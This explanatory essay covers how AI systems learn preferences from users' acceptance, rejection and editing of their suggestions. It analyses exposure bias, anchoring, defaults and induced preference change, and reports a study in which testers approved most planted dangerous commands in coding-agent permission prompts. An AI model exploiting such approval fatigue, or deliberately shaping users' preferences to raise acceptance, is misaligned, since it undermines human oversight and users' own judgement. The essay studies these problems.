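# Learning human values from reactions to an AI's own suggestions

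## How an AI learns from accepted and rejected suggestions

Many AI systems learn what people want from how people react to the systems' own suggestions. For example, a code editor proposes the next few lines, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. A mail program drafts a reply, and the user sends, edits or deletes it. A suggestion is anything a system offers a person to accept, reject or edit. Acceptance data are records of which suggestions the system showed and what the person did with each.

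Companies like these data because they are cheap. The usual alternative is to pay people to compare outputs, and in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for such comparisons at around $500,000. A product with users yields reactions all day at almost no extra cost, but those reactions cover only what the system suggested.

### From a reaction to a training signal

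A preference, at its simplest, is a person's ranking of one option above another, but training requires numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a basis for converting rankings to numbers in 1947, when they proved that a single utility function represents someone's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, such as covering every pair of options and never running in a circle. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert argues that almost none of this holds for the people who supply AI training data. Their preferences drift during and after the labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions, which training reduces to one number. A choice also shows only that someone preferred an answer to the alternatives on the screen, and that answer may still be poor.

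Engineers often use people's reactions to train a reward model, a function that scores an output by how much it predicts people will want it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of improving its chat models in production, describes one way to do this. A second model is trained to predict, from a conversation and the chat model's reply, the probability that the user will respond in a particular way, such as by giving a thumbs-up. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the second model gave to what the user actually did. If it predicted a thumbs-up with probability 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the user gave one and about 2.3 if they didn't. Meta's team tried a range of signals and ended up using two, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation, to help select replies to train on.

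Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A model, which the field calls the policy, acts. Each action earns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the average reward rises. Policy gradient methods make the adjustment directly, and Lambert reduces them to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's internal parameters, s for the situation (such as the state of an open file), a for the action (such as a suggestion), and π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out. The update makes the action more likely in future when Ψ is positive and less likely when Ψ is negative. An acceptance or a rejection of the model's suggestion can serve as the score, so nobody has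 to supply the right answer.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. Tab predicts the programmer's next action whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Cursor's engineers wanted to reduce the number of wrong suggestions, which distract people. One known remedy is a second model that decides whether to show each suggestion. Jackson and colleagues describe the one in GitHub's Copilot in 2022, a small statistical model with eleven inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers preferred to train the Tab model itself to learn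 when to show nothing, so they included a penalty for unwanted suggestions in the reward.

Their illustration runs as follows. Suppose a suggestion ought to appear only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Give the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, then showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

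which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Take a hundred situations in which p is 40%. Forty acceptances earn 30 points, sixty rejections cost 15, and showing the suggestion comes out 15 ahead. With p at 10% the same sum gives 7.5 minus 22.5, a loss of 15, and the zero for showing nothing is the better deal. There is nothing special about a quarter. A reward of 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection puts the threshold at c, so the choice of c is a judgement about how many interruptions one useful completion is worth. At 25% the exchange rate is three to one. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, since it takes in the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

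The policy gradient formula gives the right average only if the suggestions come from the model being trained. After one update, the logged suggestions come from the previous model. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most AI companies release a new model every few months. Each round of data comes from people reacting to the model trained in the previous round, which causes other problems as the rounds accumulate.

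C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (12 September 2025) reported that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make a suggestion, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but the number of rejections fell. For example, suppose the old acceptance rate was 30%, close to the 31% that *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports for the JetBrains code editors. Then every 100 old suggestions brought 70 rejections, and the 79 that replace them bring about 49.

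That is an improvement for anyone trying to concentrate, but it is weaker evidence that the model better predicts what programmers want, because the acceptance rate also rises when a system stops making its riskier guesses. GitHub saw almost the same changes in November 2025, with 24.5% fewer suggestions and a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, from a model it had refined using another AI's judgments rather than users' acceptances. GitHub's *The road to better completions* recounts that the original Copilot aimed for the highest acceptance rate possible, until the team realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that people accept and then keep.

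### When people edit

People's reactions to a Tab suggestion are close to a yes or a no. With longer suggestions, people may also make edits, which are more informative because they contain at least part of what people wanted instead.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) train a code-completion model on the code programmers end up with after a suggestion. Their software records the code before and after the cursor when a suggestion appears. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes either piece of that code, the software takes whatever is now between the two pieces as the right answer. Another language model trims this to a sensible length, and the completion model trains to produce it. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as ground truth, arguing that programmers are responsible for the outcome and so correct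 mistakes. This argument is fair for code that has to run, but weaker where the final text began as the suggestion and several different texts would have been acceptable.

Researchers have used email as a test case for learning from a user's edits. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) scores a draft by its edit distance, the number of word-pieces the user inserts, deletes or replaces, so an unedited draft counts as perfect. It also lets preferences vary with the occasion, since a person may want one style for a friend and another for a colleague. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) includes a simulated "weak user" that has several preferences but acts on only some of them each time, so it may leave a sentence it dislikes unchanged. The users in both papers are language models, so neither paper shows how often real people leave text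 they dislike unchanged.

### A mail assistant, and four ways a suggestion gets into the data

Mail assistants that draft replies are already on sale. Kim (2026), in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, announced that Gmail's AI Inbox now drafts a response when an email needs a quick reply, so the user can review it and respond in seconds. Suppose a colleague asks Ruth to comment on a report by Friday. Her mail assistant drafts "Happy to, you'll have my comments by Friday," and she presses send. The log gains one acceptance, and the next round of training makes similar drafts more likely.

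Perhaps Ruth was glad to help. But the suggestion may have shaped the record in any of four ways.

The assistant chose which drafts the user judged. It drafted a yes, so she never saw a draft that declined or asked for another week, and the log doesn't show how she would have reacted to one. This kind of error is called exposure bias. Gmail's engineers ran into the underlying problem a decade ago with a feature that suggested three short answers to a message. As *Smart Reply* (2016) explains, their model gave high scores to positive answers and low scores to negative ones, so they added a rule. If the top answers included a yes and none of the three was a no, a negative answer took third place, "to give the user a real choice". The feature also stayed off for messages with open-ended questions or sensitive topics, so there were no reactions to learn from in those cases. JetBrains has the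 same difficulty with the filters that hide weak code completions. To train a new filter, its engineers must first switch off the old one, de Moor and colleagues write, "to avoid a biased label distribution". This annoys users, so the data for training filters remain scarce.

When the assistant suggests Friday, Ruth changes it to Monday, but on her own she would have offered the following Wednesday. This is the anchoring effect, the pull of a person's answer towards a value they saw first. It can make edits misleading, because Monday looks like Ruth's correction but is still partly influenced by the assistant's Friday. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of how closely people stick to a draft. In its experiment, 126 participants each answered nine emails on a phone: three by hand, three with a tool that wrote the whole reply, and three with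 a tool that suggested single sentences. With the whole-reply tool, participants sent 77.8% of the emails without any manual edit, and when they did edit, they changed about twelve words on average. Replies averaged 536 characters with that tool and 303 when written by hand. Anchoring could explain these results, but so could good drafts or a wish to finish.

Ruth accepted the AI's suggested yes because it took one tap. She would rather have said no, but that meant deleting the draft and writing a tactful refusal. This is the default effect, people's tendency to end up with whatever happens if they do nothing, or whatever takes the least effort. A default affects whether Ruth writes her own reply at all, while an anchor shifts what she writes if she does. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who write with AI, said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

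Zindulka and colleagues gave participants a briefing for each email (for example, that they were not free on a certain date) but did not show it to the AI, so they could check whether people accepted convenient replies that missed key points. Of the replies written by hand, 13% missed a key point, compared with 18% of those written with the whole-reply tool, a difference that may be chance. But of the 83 replies that people let either tool write entirely without their input, 49% missed a key point. Participants chose when to give no input, so part of that gap may reflect carelessness they would have shown without the tools. The AI-written replies that missed a key point would still count as successes in acceptance data.

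The assistant may also have changed what Ruth wants. After a year of obliging drafts, she may have come to like being the colleague who says yes. This is induced preference change, in which the system changes what a person wants and not just what they report. Selection, anchoring and defaults distort the record of Ruth's wishes without changing the wishes themselves. If the assistant has changed her wishes, the record may accurately reflect what she wants now, but she wants it partly because of the assistant. The log would show the same rising acceptance rate whether the assistant had adapted to Ruth or she had adapted to it.

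A log entry that records only the draft shown and the draft sent is consistent with all of these explanations, including the one in which Ruth was happy to help. Cursor's formula doesn't separate them either, because its p is the probability that someone presses Tab, whatever their reason. Inferring what people want from what they accept requires a response model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences and circumstances together produce an acceptance or a rejection. The crudest response model is that people accept what they want and reject the rest. A system that rewards acceptance and treats the result as a measure of what people want has adopted this model, even if nobody wrote it down. For Ruth, a response model has to infer what she would have wanted from records of what she did with the drafts she was shown. If the drafts have changed her, it is also unclear whether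 to infer what she wanted before the change or after it.

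## What an acceptance does and does not show

Economists and psychologists have a better response model than "people accept what they want and reject the rest". In a logistic choice model, a person usually picks the option they value more, but not always, and they slip more often when the options are close. When Ruth's assistant drafts a reply, she can send it or do whatever she would have done without it, such as writing her own. If u stands for how much she values each option, the model is

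log-odds of acceptance = b(u(suggestion) − u(alternative))

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. They are 0 when the chance of acceptance is 50%, 1.39 when it is 80% and −1.39 when it is 20%. The number b measures how reliably Ruth acts on her preferences. At b = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and as b grows she becomes almost certain to choose the one she values more.

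Defaults and anchors have no place in this equation yet, so it needs another term:

log-odds of acceptance = b(u(suggestion) − u(alternative)) + d

Here d is the pull of the suggestion, meaning whatever makes Ruth more likely to accept a draft because it is in front of her rather than because she values it. If she accepts 80% of the drafts that agree to a request, the right-hand side must equal 1.39, and many combinations of its terms give that result.

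| Preference, b(u(suggestion) − u(alternative)) | Pull, d | Acceptance rate | Acceptance rate if the pull were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.70 | 80% | 67% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
| −0.61 | 2.00 | 80% | 35% |

In the bottom row, Ruth would rather write her own replies, yet she still accepts 80% of the drafts. Another thousand acceptances and rejections would make the 80% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which row is correct.

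Comparisons between drafts can still be accurate if the pull is the same for every draft, because it then cancels when acceptance rates are compared. Suppose Ruth accepts 80% of the drafts that promise comments by Friday and 60% of those that promise them by Monday. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and if her alternative is the same each time, the gap of 0.98 reflects only her preferences. The assistant could therefore rank its drafts correctly and still be wrong about whether any of them is better than what Ruth would have written, which it needs to know to decide whether to show a draft at all. The pull probably varies, though, because a long draft takes more work to replace than a short one, and that would make the ranking unreliable too.

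### Why watching more closely doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same problem affects any attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do, if they may be irrational in unknown ways.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including habits and biases. It assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless.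 Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The paper's main result is that we can't identify what Ruth wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists normally do when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and some absurd explanations are very short. One is that Ruth wants nothing and sends drafts by reflex. Another is that she wants only to do exactly what she does, which makes her perfectly rational. Either program is barely longer than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter than that. We can also take a sensible explanation and reverse both halves, so that Ruth hates helping colleagues and reliably picks what she likes least. This predicts the same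 behaviour with a program only a few characters longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its exact opposite.

The remaining step in the argument is that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to specify which of Ruth's habits are mistakes and how big each mistake is. For instance, it has to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person may give different answers on different days, so behaviour alone can't show which habits are mistakes.

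This is the weakest step. Ruth is complicated, so a sensible explanation of her is bound to be complicated too, but the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may well use her wants and her biases. If it does, the sensible explanation is about as simple as any other. The reversed explanation would be about as simple too, so this reply does not answer the part of the argument about reversal.

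A company that only needs to forecast what Ruth will accept doesn't need to know which of these explanations is right, since they all lead to the same forecast. But they have different implications for what she would do without the draft and whether the draft helped her.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and lapses all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, will settle the rest. For Ruth, a modest assumption is that the pull is equally strong whichever answer the assistant drafts. An assistant that drafted a yes on some days and a no on others could then estimate d. It would need both the assumption and the variation, because the theorem holds even for an observer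 who has seen a person's response in every possible situation, and the assumption alone leaves all four rows of the table possible. Setting d to zero, as the crudest response model in effect does, would also settle the matter.

### What the person was choosing between

The model also contains u(alternative), but the log seldom records what the alternative was. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general framework that treats every kind of feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(b × value), which reduces to the logistic model above when there are two options. The learner also needs a "grounding function", which translates each option into something the system could do, so that the options' values can be compared.

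Sometimes the options are on the screen, as when someone compares two answers, but more often they are implicit. If a person switches a robot off, the learner compares the robot stopping there with the robot finishing what it had begun. Experiments show that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. On that reading, a user who rejects a decent draft from a usually excellent assistant is comparing it with the draft they expected, which is not in the log.

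Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get an implicit set wrong, because nobody observes it. Suppose, for example, that a learner is weighing two hypotheses: either Ruth values saying yes at 2 and any other reply at 0, or she values saying no at 2 and any other reply at 0. The learner assumes she chose among three replies (yes, no, and a request for more time) with b = 1, so it calculates that she would say yes with 79% probability under the first hypothesis and 11% under the second. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that Ruth is willing by about 7.4, so a learner that began at 50% is 98% sure after two. But if Ruth was reading on her phone between meetings and considered only sending what was there, she would have pressed send under either hypothesis, and the learner should still be at 50%.

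Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot infers the person's preferences while mistaken about which routes the person could have shown it. Usually the mistake was too small to change the robot's behaviour. Some mistakes helped by making the robot more confident of something true. The researchers proved that the gains and losses cancel on average if the person would choose the same route from the real set of routes as from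 the assumed one, and the case with the two sets swapped is equally likely.

The worst results came when the robot assumed the person had a best option that they didn't have, and also overlooked some options they did have. Losses could then be ten times as large as the largest loss in the most similar cases. At the extreme, the person's choice looked like the worst one available, and the robot learned the opposite of the truth. A mail assistant can easily make part of this mistake. If the learner assumes Ruth could have picked any draft the assistant could have written, it will treat drafts she never saw as drafts she turned down.

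### Why people press accept

Interviews give some idea of what belongs in each term. For *Reactive Writers*, 19 people wrote a short opinion piece about social media with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. They then watched a replay of the session and explained their decisions. They accepted suggestions because they agreed with them, admired the prose, found it easier to judge a sentence than to compose one, or saw the suggestion as the default and kept it unless something was wrong.

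Accepting a suggestion could mean very little. One participant accepted sentences because they didn't contradict anything the participant planned to say. Another disliked the assistant's slant but accepted a few suggestions to see how the tool worked, while thinking about how to delete them. A third read the first four sentences carefully and then began "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". Rejection did not always mean disagreement either, since one participant turned down a suggestion that seemed "fine" to make the point in their own way.

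Agreement with the content belongs in u, and pressing Tab without reading the suggestion belongs in d. Saved effort could go in either, depending on what the designer wants to know. If the question is which tool gets Ruth through her inbox, saved effort belongs in u, because typing less is part of what she wants. It belongs in d when the designer is asking whether Ruth is willing to read a colleague's report, since the saved typing then distorts the answer. The designer has to choose the question, because the data can't determine which effects count as preference and which as pull.

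The same paper analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, some with a similar assistant and some with none. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They also wrote more about the topics it raised, even after the researchers accounted for accepted text. In the interviews, some people who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it. The response model treats u(alternative) as the value of what Ruth would have done anyway, but once she has read the draft, the reply she writes instead may be partly a response to it. The participants felt in control because they could always change the text, so asking them about the assistant's influence would have missed much of it. Still, this assistant was one-sided by design, and 19 interviews can show that some people have a given reason, but not how common it is.

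Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on more than the suggestion itself. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 535 programmers at Microsoft who used the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, a much weaker system than today's. They accepted 21.4% of suggestions. In a separate group of 21, each programmer reviewed a session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as checking a suggestion, thinking about something else or reading documentation. A statistical model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the ordinary log alone and 83.6% with the labels added.

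Mozannar and colleagues wanted to predict how much time a suggestion would save. By their reasoning, a suggestion is worth showing if its probability of being accepted exceeds the time it takes to wait for it and check it, divided by the time that accepting it saves. If waiting and checking take three seconds and an acceptance saves twenty, the threshold is 15%. But they couldn't predict these times well from the logs. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they predicted acceptance instead.

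They then tested what would happen if a system chose its suggestions by predicted acceptance. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to score the fragments. Ideally the complete solution would score highest. But when the model's input already included a line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment for over 60 of the problems ended within the first fifth, and for at least 40 it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. They had predicted something like this, because a short fragment is safer to accept even though it does less of the work. If each of five lines has an independent 90% chance of being right, the first line is right 90% of the time, but all five are right only 59% of the time.

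Some of this bias may come from Copilot itself, because the scoring model learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short. But GitHub's own engineers had the same worry about rewarding acceptance. The limited choice offered to programmers helps to explain the bias, since someone who accepts one word has only preferred it to no suggestion and might have preferred the finished function.

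### Answers with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that people have preferences for the model to find. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers who train AI on human ratings have paid this too little attention. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as a question the person misread. The fourth kind is a genuine preference. They argue that only genuine preferences are fit to use directly as a training signal.

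Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When the same person had scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with identical content, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of whether an item gave people anything to have a preference about.

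In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, so their inconsistency didn't average out. This is good evidence that the verdicts depend on whose answers count, but weaker evidence that the consistent raters are right. Someone who gives every prompt a 95 is perfectly consistent, and people who score near the top of a scale have less room to vary, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

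A good objection to reading much into inconsistency is that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer A. The logistic model easily represents this as a small difference in u. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they note that the same 75% could come from someone who has no preference, or who is reacting to the wording or order of the options.

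With acceptance data the objection is weaker, because the pull always favours the same side. If Ruth doesn't care whether an email ends "Best" or "Kind regards", her preference term is zero and the log-odds of acceptance equal d. With d at 1.10 she accepts 75% of the time, just as someone with a weak preference and no pull would. People who don't care may give scattered answers in a survey, but in an acceptance log they mostly side with the suggestion. Repeating the question, one of the paper's tests for non-attitudes, wouldn't help much either. If the pull is strong, a person who accepts everything out of indifference looks as consistent as a person with firm views.

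### How much a yes can carry

Even with no pull at all, a record of yeses and noes contains little information when nearly every answer is yes. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If people accept a share p of suggestions, the average information per answer is at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 90%, and 0.19 bits when p is 97%. These figures are upper limits and cover everything that influenced the answer, so Ruth's 0.47 bits reflect her hurry and the draft's influence on her as well as her preferences. At a 90% acceptance rate, a rejection is far more informative than an acceptance, carrying 3.3 bits compared with 0.15.

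Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes. An answer about a plan therefore carries at most 0.96 bits of information, about five times the maximum for an answer about a command.

Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine, in which case approving 97% of them could be correct. To see how carefully people check, the company ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands had not become more desirable by then, so d had probably grown, unless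 the testers who got that far were more careless to begin with.

An approval here is weak evidence that a command was safe. Users approve 97% of ordinary requests, and the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. If both figures applied to the same people, an approval would raise the odds that a command was safe by only about 12%. The comparison is rough because the testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

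Some approvals involve no decision. New users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it even more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic. If a log counts those actions as approvals, it includes approvals that users were never asked to give.

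## Measuring how far a suggestion pulls the answer

When Ruth's assistant suggested Friday for her comments, she changed it to Monday, though on her own she would have offered the following Wednesday. Her own date was five days after the suggested one and her answer was three days after it, so the suggestion moved her two-fifths of the way. When an answer is a number, a date or a rating, one formula describes this pull:

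answer = (1 − k) × own value + k × suggestion

At k = 0 the suggestion makes no difference, and at k = 1 the person repeats it. Ruth's k is 0.4, which we can work out only because the example includes the day she would have chosen without a suggestion, Wednesday. A real log would contain only the suggestion, Monday, and her answer, Friday, so we would have to find k some other way.

### Anchors that carry no information

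Psychologists first measured the pull with numbers unrelated to the question. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 typically estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so k was about 0.36. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

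The question about Africa has a correct answer. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether an arbitrary number also changes what people will pay for things. In its best-known experiment, 55 students wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, such as wine and computer equipment, and then bid for them. The fifth of students with the highest digits bid $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest bid $16. Those two groups' digits should average about 80 apart, so the $40 difference in bids puts k near 0.5. Yet students still offered more for the better of two similar products. Ariely and colleagues concluded that an arbitrary starting point can produce answers that look as if they came from stable preferences.

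This result has not held up well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with common market goods and found "very weak anchoring effects", according to their abstract, which Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Arbitrary numbers may have little effect on the price people put on things they buy regularly. But an AI's suggestion isn't arbitrary, so experiments with recommendations are better evidence about acceptance data.

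### Ratings after a recommendation

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like something, often as a number of stars. Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang ran three experiments on whether seeing the prediction changes the person's own rating. They reported the experiments in a workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), and then in a journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

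In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers showed some of them a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, presented as the system's prediction of that viewer's rating, and showed the rest no prediction. Viewers who saw 4.5 before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 rated it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. The 0.70-star gap between the 4.5 and 1.5 groups is 0.71 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-to-large effect.

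Some viewers saw the made-up prediction only after the episode, and the effect was about the same (3.43 and 2.88). The prediction must have affected them as they chose a rating, because they had already watched the show and it could no longer change how much they enjoyed it.

The low prediction lowered the average by 0.44, while the high one raised it by only 0.26, so the low one seemed to have a stronger pull. Adomavicius and colleagues treated this as an asymmetry to investigate, but the formula already accounts for it, because 1.5 is further than 4.5 from the 3.22 that viewers gave unprompted. With k at 0.23, the formula predicts averages of 2.82 and 3.52, both within 0.04 of the observed averages.

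Other viewers read that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative. The gap between high and low then fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, and the remaining gap could be chance. The journal article concludes that the pull depends on how reliable the system seems, so it can't be a purely numerical effect. That is plausible, but the evidence isn't strong, because the two gaps differ by 0.45 stars and, with about 30 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.35.

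In the second experiment, 197 people rated shows they knew, and a real recommender system used those ratings to predict how much they would like a new one. The researchers showed the prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5 stars, or hid it. Ratings of the new show averaged 0.40 stars above the system's true prediction among people who saw a raised prediction, and 0.12 stars below it among people who saw a lowered one.

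The average was 0.13 with an unchanged prediction and 0.14 with no prediction. The formula also gives this result, because pulling each person's answer towards their own prediction hardly changes the average if predictions are roughly right on average. The pull still hides how wrong the system was about individuals, so the similar averages don't show that honest predictions are harmless.

The third experiment used jokes so that each of 61 people could give many ratings. Each person rated 40 jokes, each shown with a prediction beside it. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of these predictions by between 0.5 and 1.5 stars. The effect was close to linear, and each star added to the prediction raised the rating by 0.35 stars on average.

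In all three experiments the high and low predictions were three stars apart, so k is the gap in ratings divided by three.

| Experiment | Prediction shown | Gap in ratings | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, confident wording, before viewing | 1.5 or 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, tentative wording | 1.5 or 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various shows | real prediction ± 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | real prediction ± 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

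A later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), gives 0.35 as the typical figure and reports that the effect also appears with films and songs. The pull was smaller in the television experiments, so designers cannot assume that 0.35 applies elsewhere.

### Prices and labels

People in those experiments had little reason to care about their ratings, so in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) the same team let people buy digital songs at a price they named, up to 99 cents. When the displayed ratings were random, each extra star raised that price by about 3.5 cents. The effect was 2.2 cents when the team displayed real predictions that it had shifted up or down, and 2.0 cents when people also had to listen to a sample of each song before pricing it. For comparison, an extra star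 in the system's true prediction went with a price 6 to 9 cents higher.

The review reports an effect of almost 20% per star. The regressions in the paper's online appendix give about 18%, 13% and 10% for the three experiments, so the review's figure fits the random ratings best. Even 10% is notable, because people were spending real money on a song they had just sampled. They also answered in cents, so they weren't simply copying the number of stars.

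Suggestions from language models can have a larger effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from recorded conversations. In the main set of 200 excerpts, New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 and vaccines. There were 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's.

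Annotators who worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions endorsed 40% of its labels by majority vote. Those who saw the suggestions endorsed 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. So more than two-thirds of the labels that would otherwise have failed gained a majority when annotators saw the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

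Schroeder and colleagues then graded the model against the labels, as a developer might, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same model, GPT-4, scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the New Yorkers. People labelling alone found 4 cases of "basing decisions on data", which made it the rarest of the New Yorkers' personal reasons for getting vaccinated, while people who saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19.

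### Estimating k

Comparing answers with suggestions in an ordinary log does not measure k. If a system predicted everyone's taste perfectly, every answer would match the suggestion, and k would appear to be 1 even if the suggestions had changed nobody's answer.

Choosing the suggestion at random solves this. Suppose people would rate a film 3 on average if left alone. If a random half of them see a suggestion of 4 and the rest see 2, the two groups' own values should be about equal, so any gap between their answers comes from the suggestion. If they answer 3.4 and 2.6 on average, then k is 0.8 divided by 2, or 0.4. A third group that sees no suggestion should average 3. Its answers show people's own values, and comparing them with the other groups' answers shows whether the pull is equally strong upwards and downwards.

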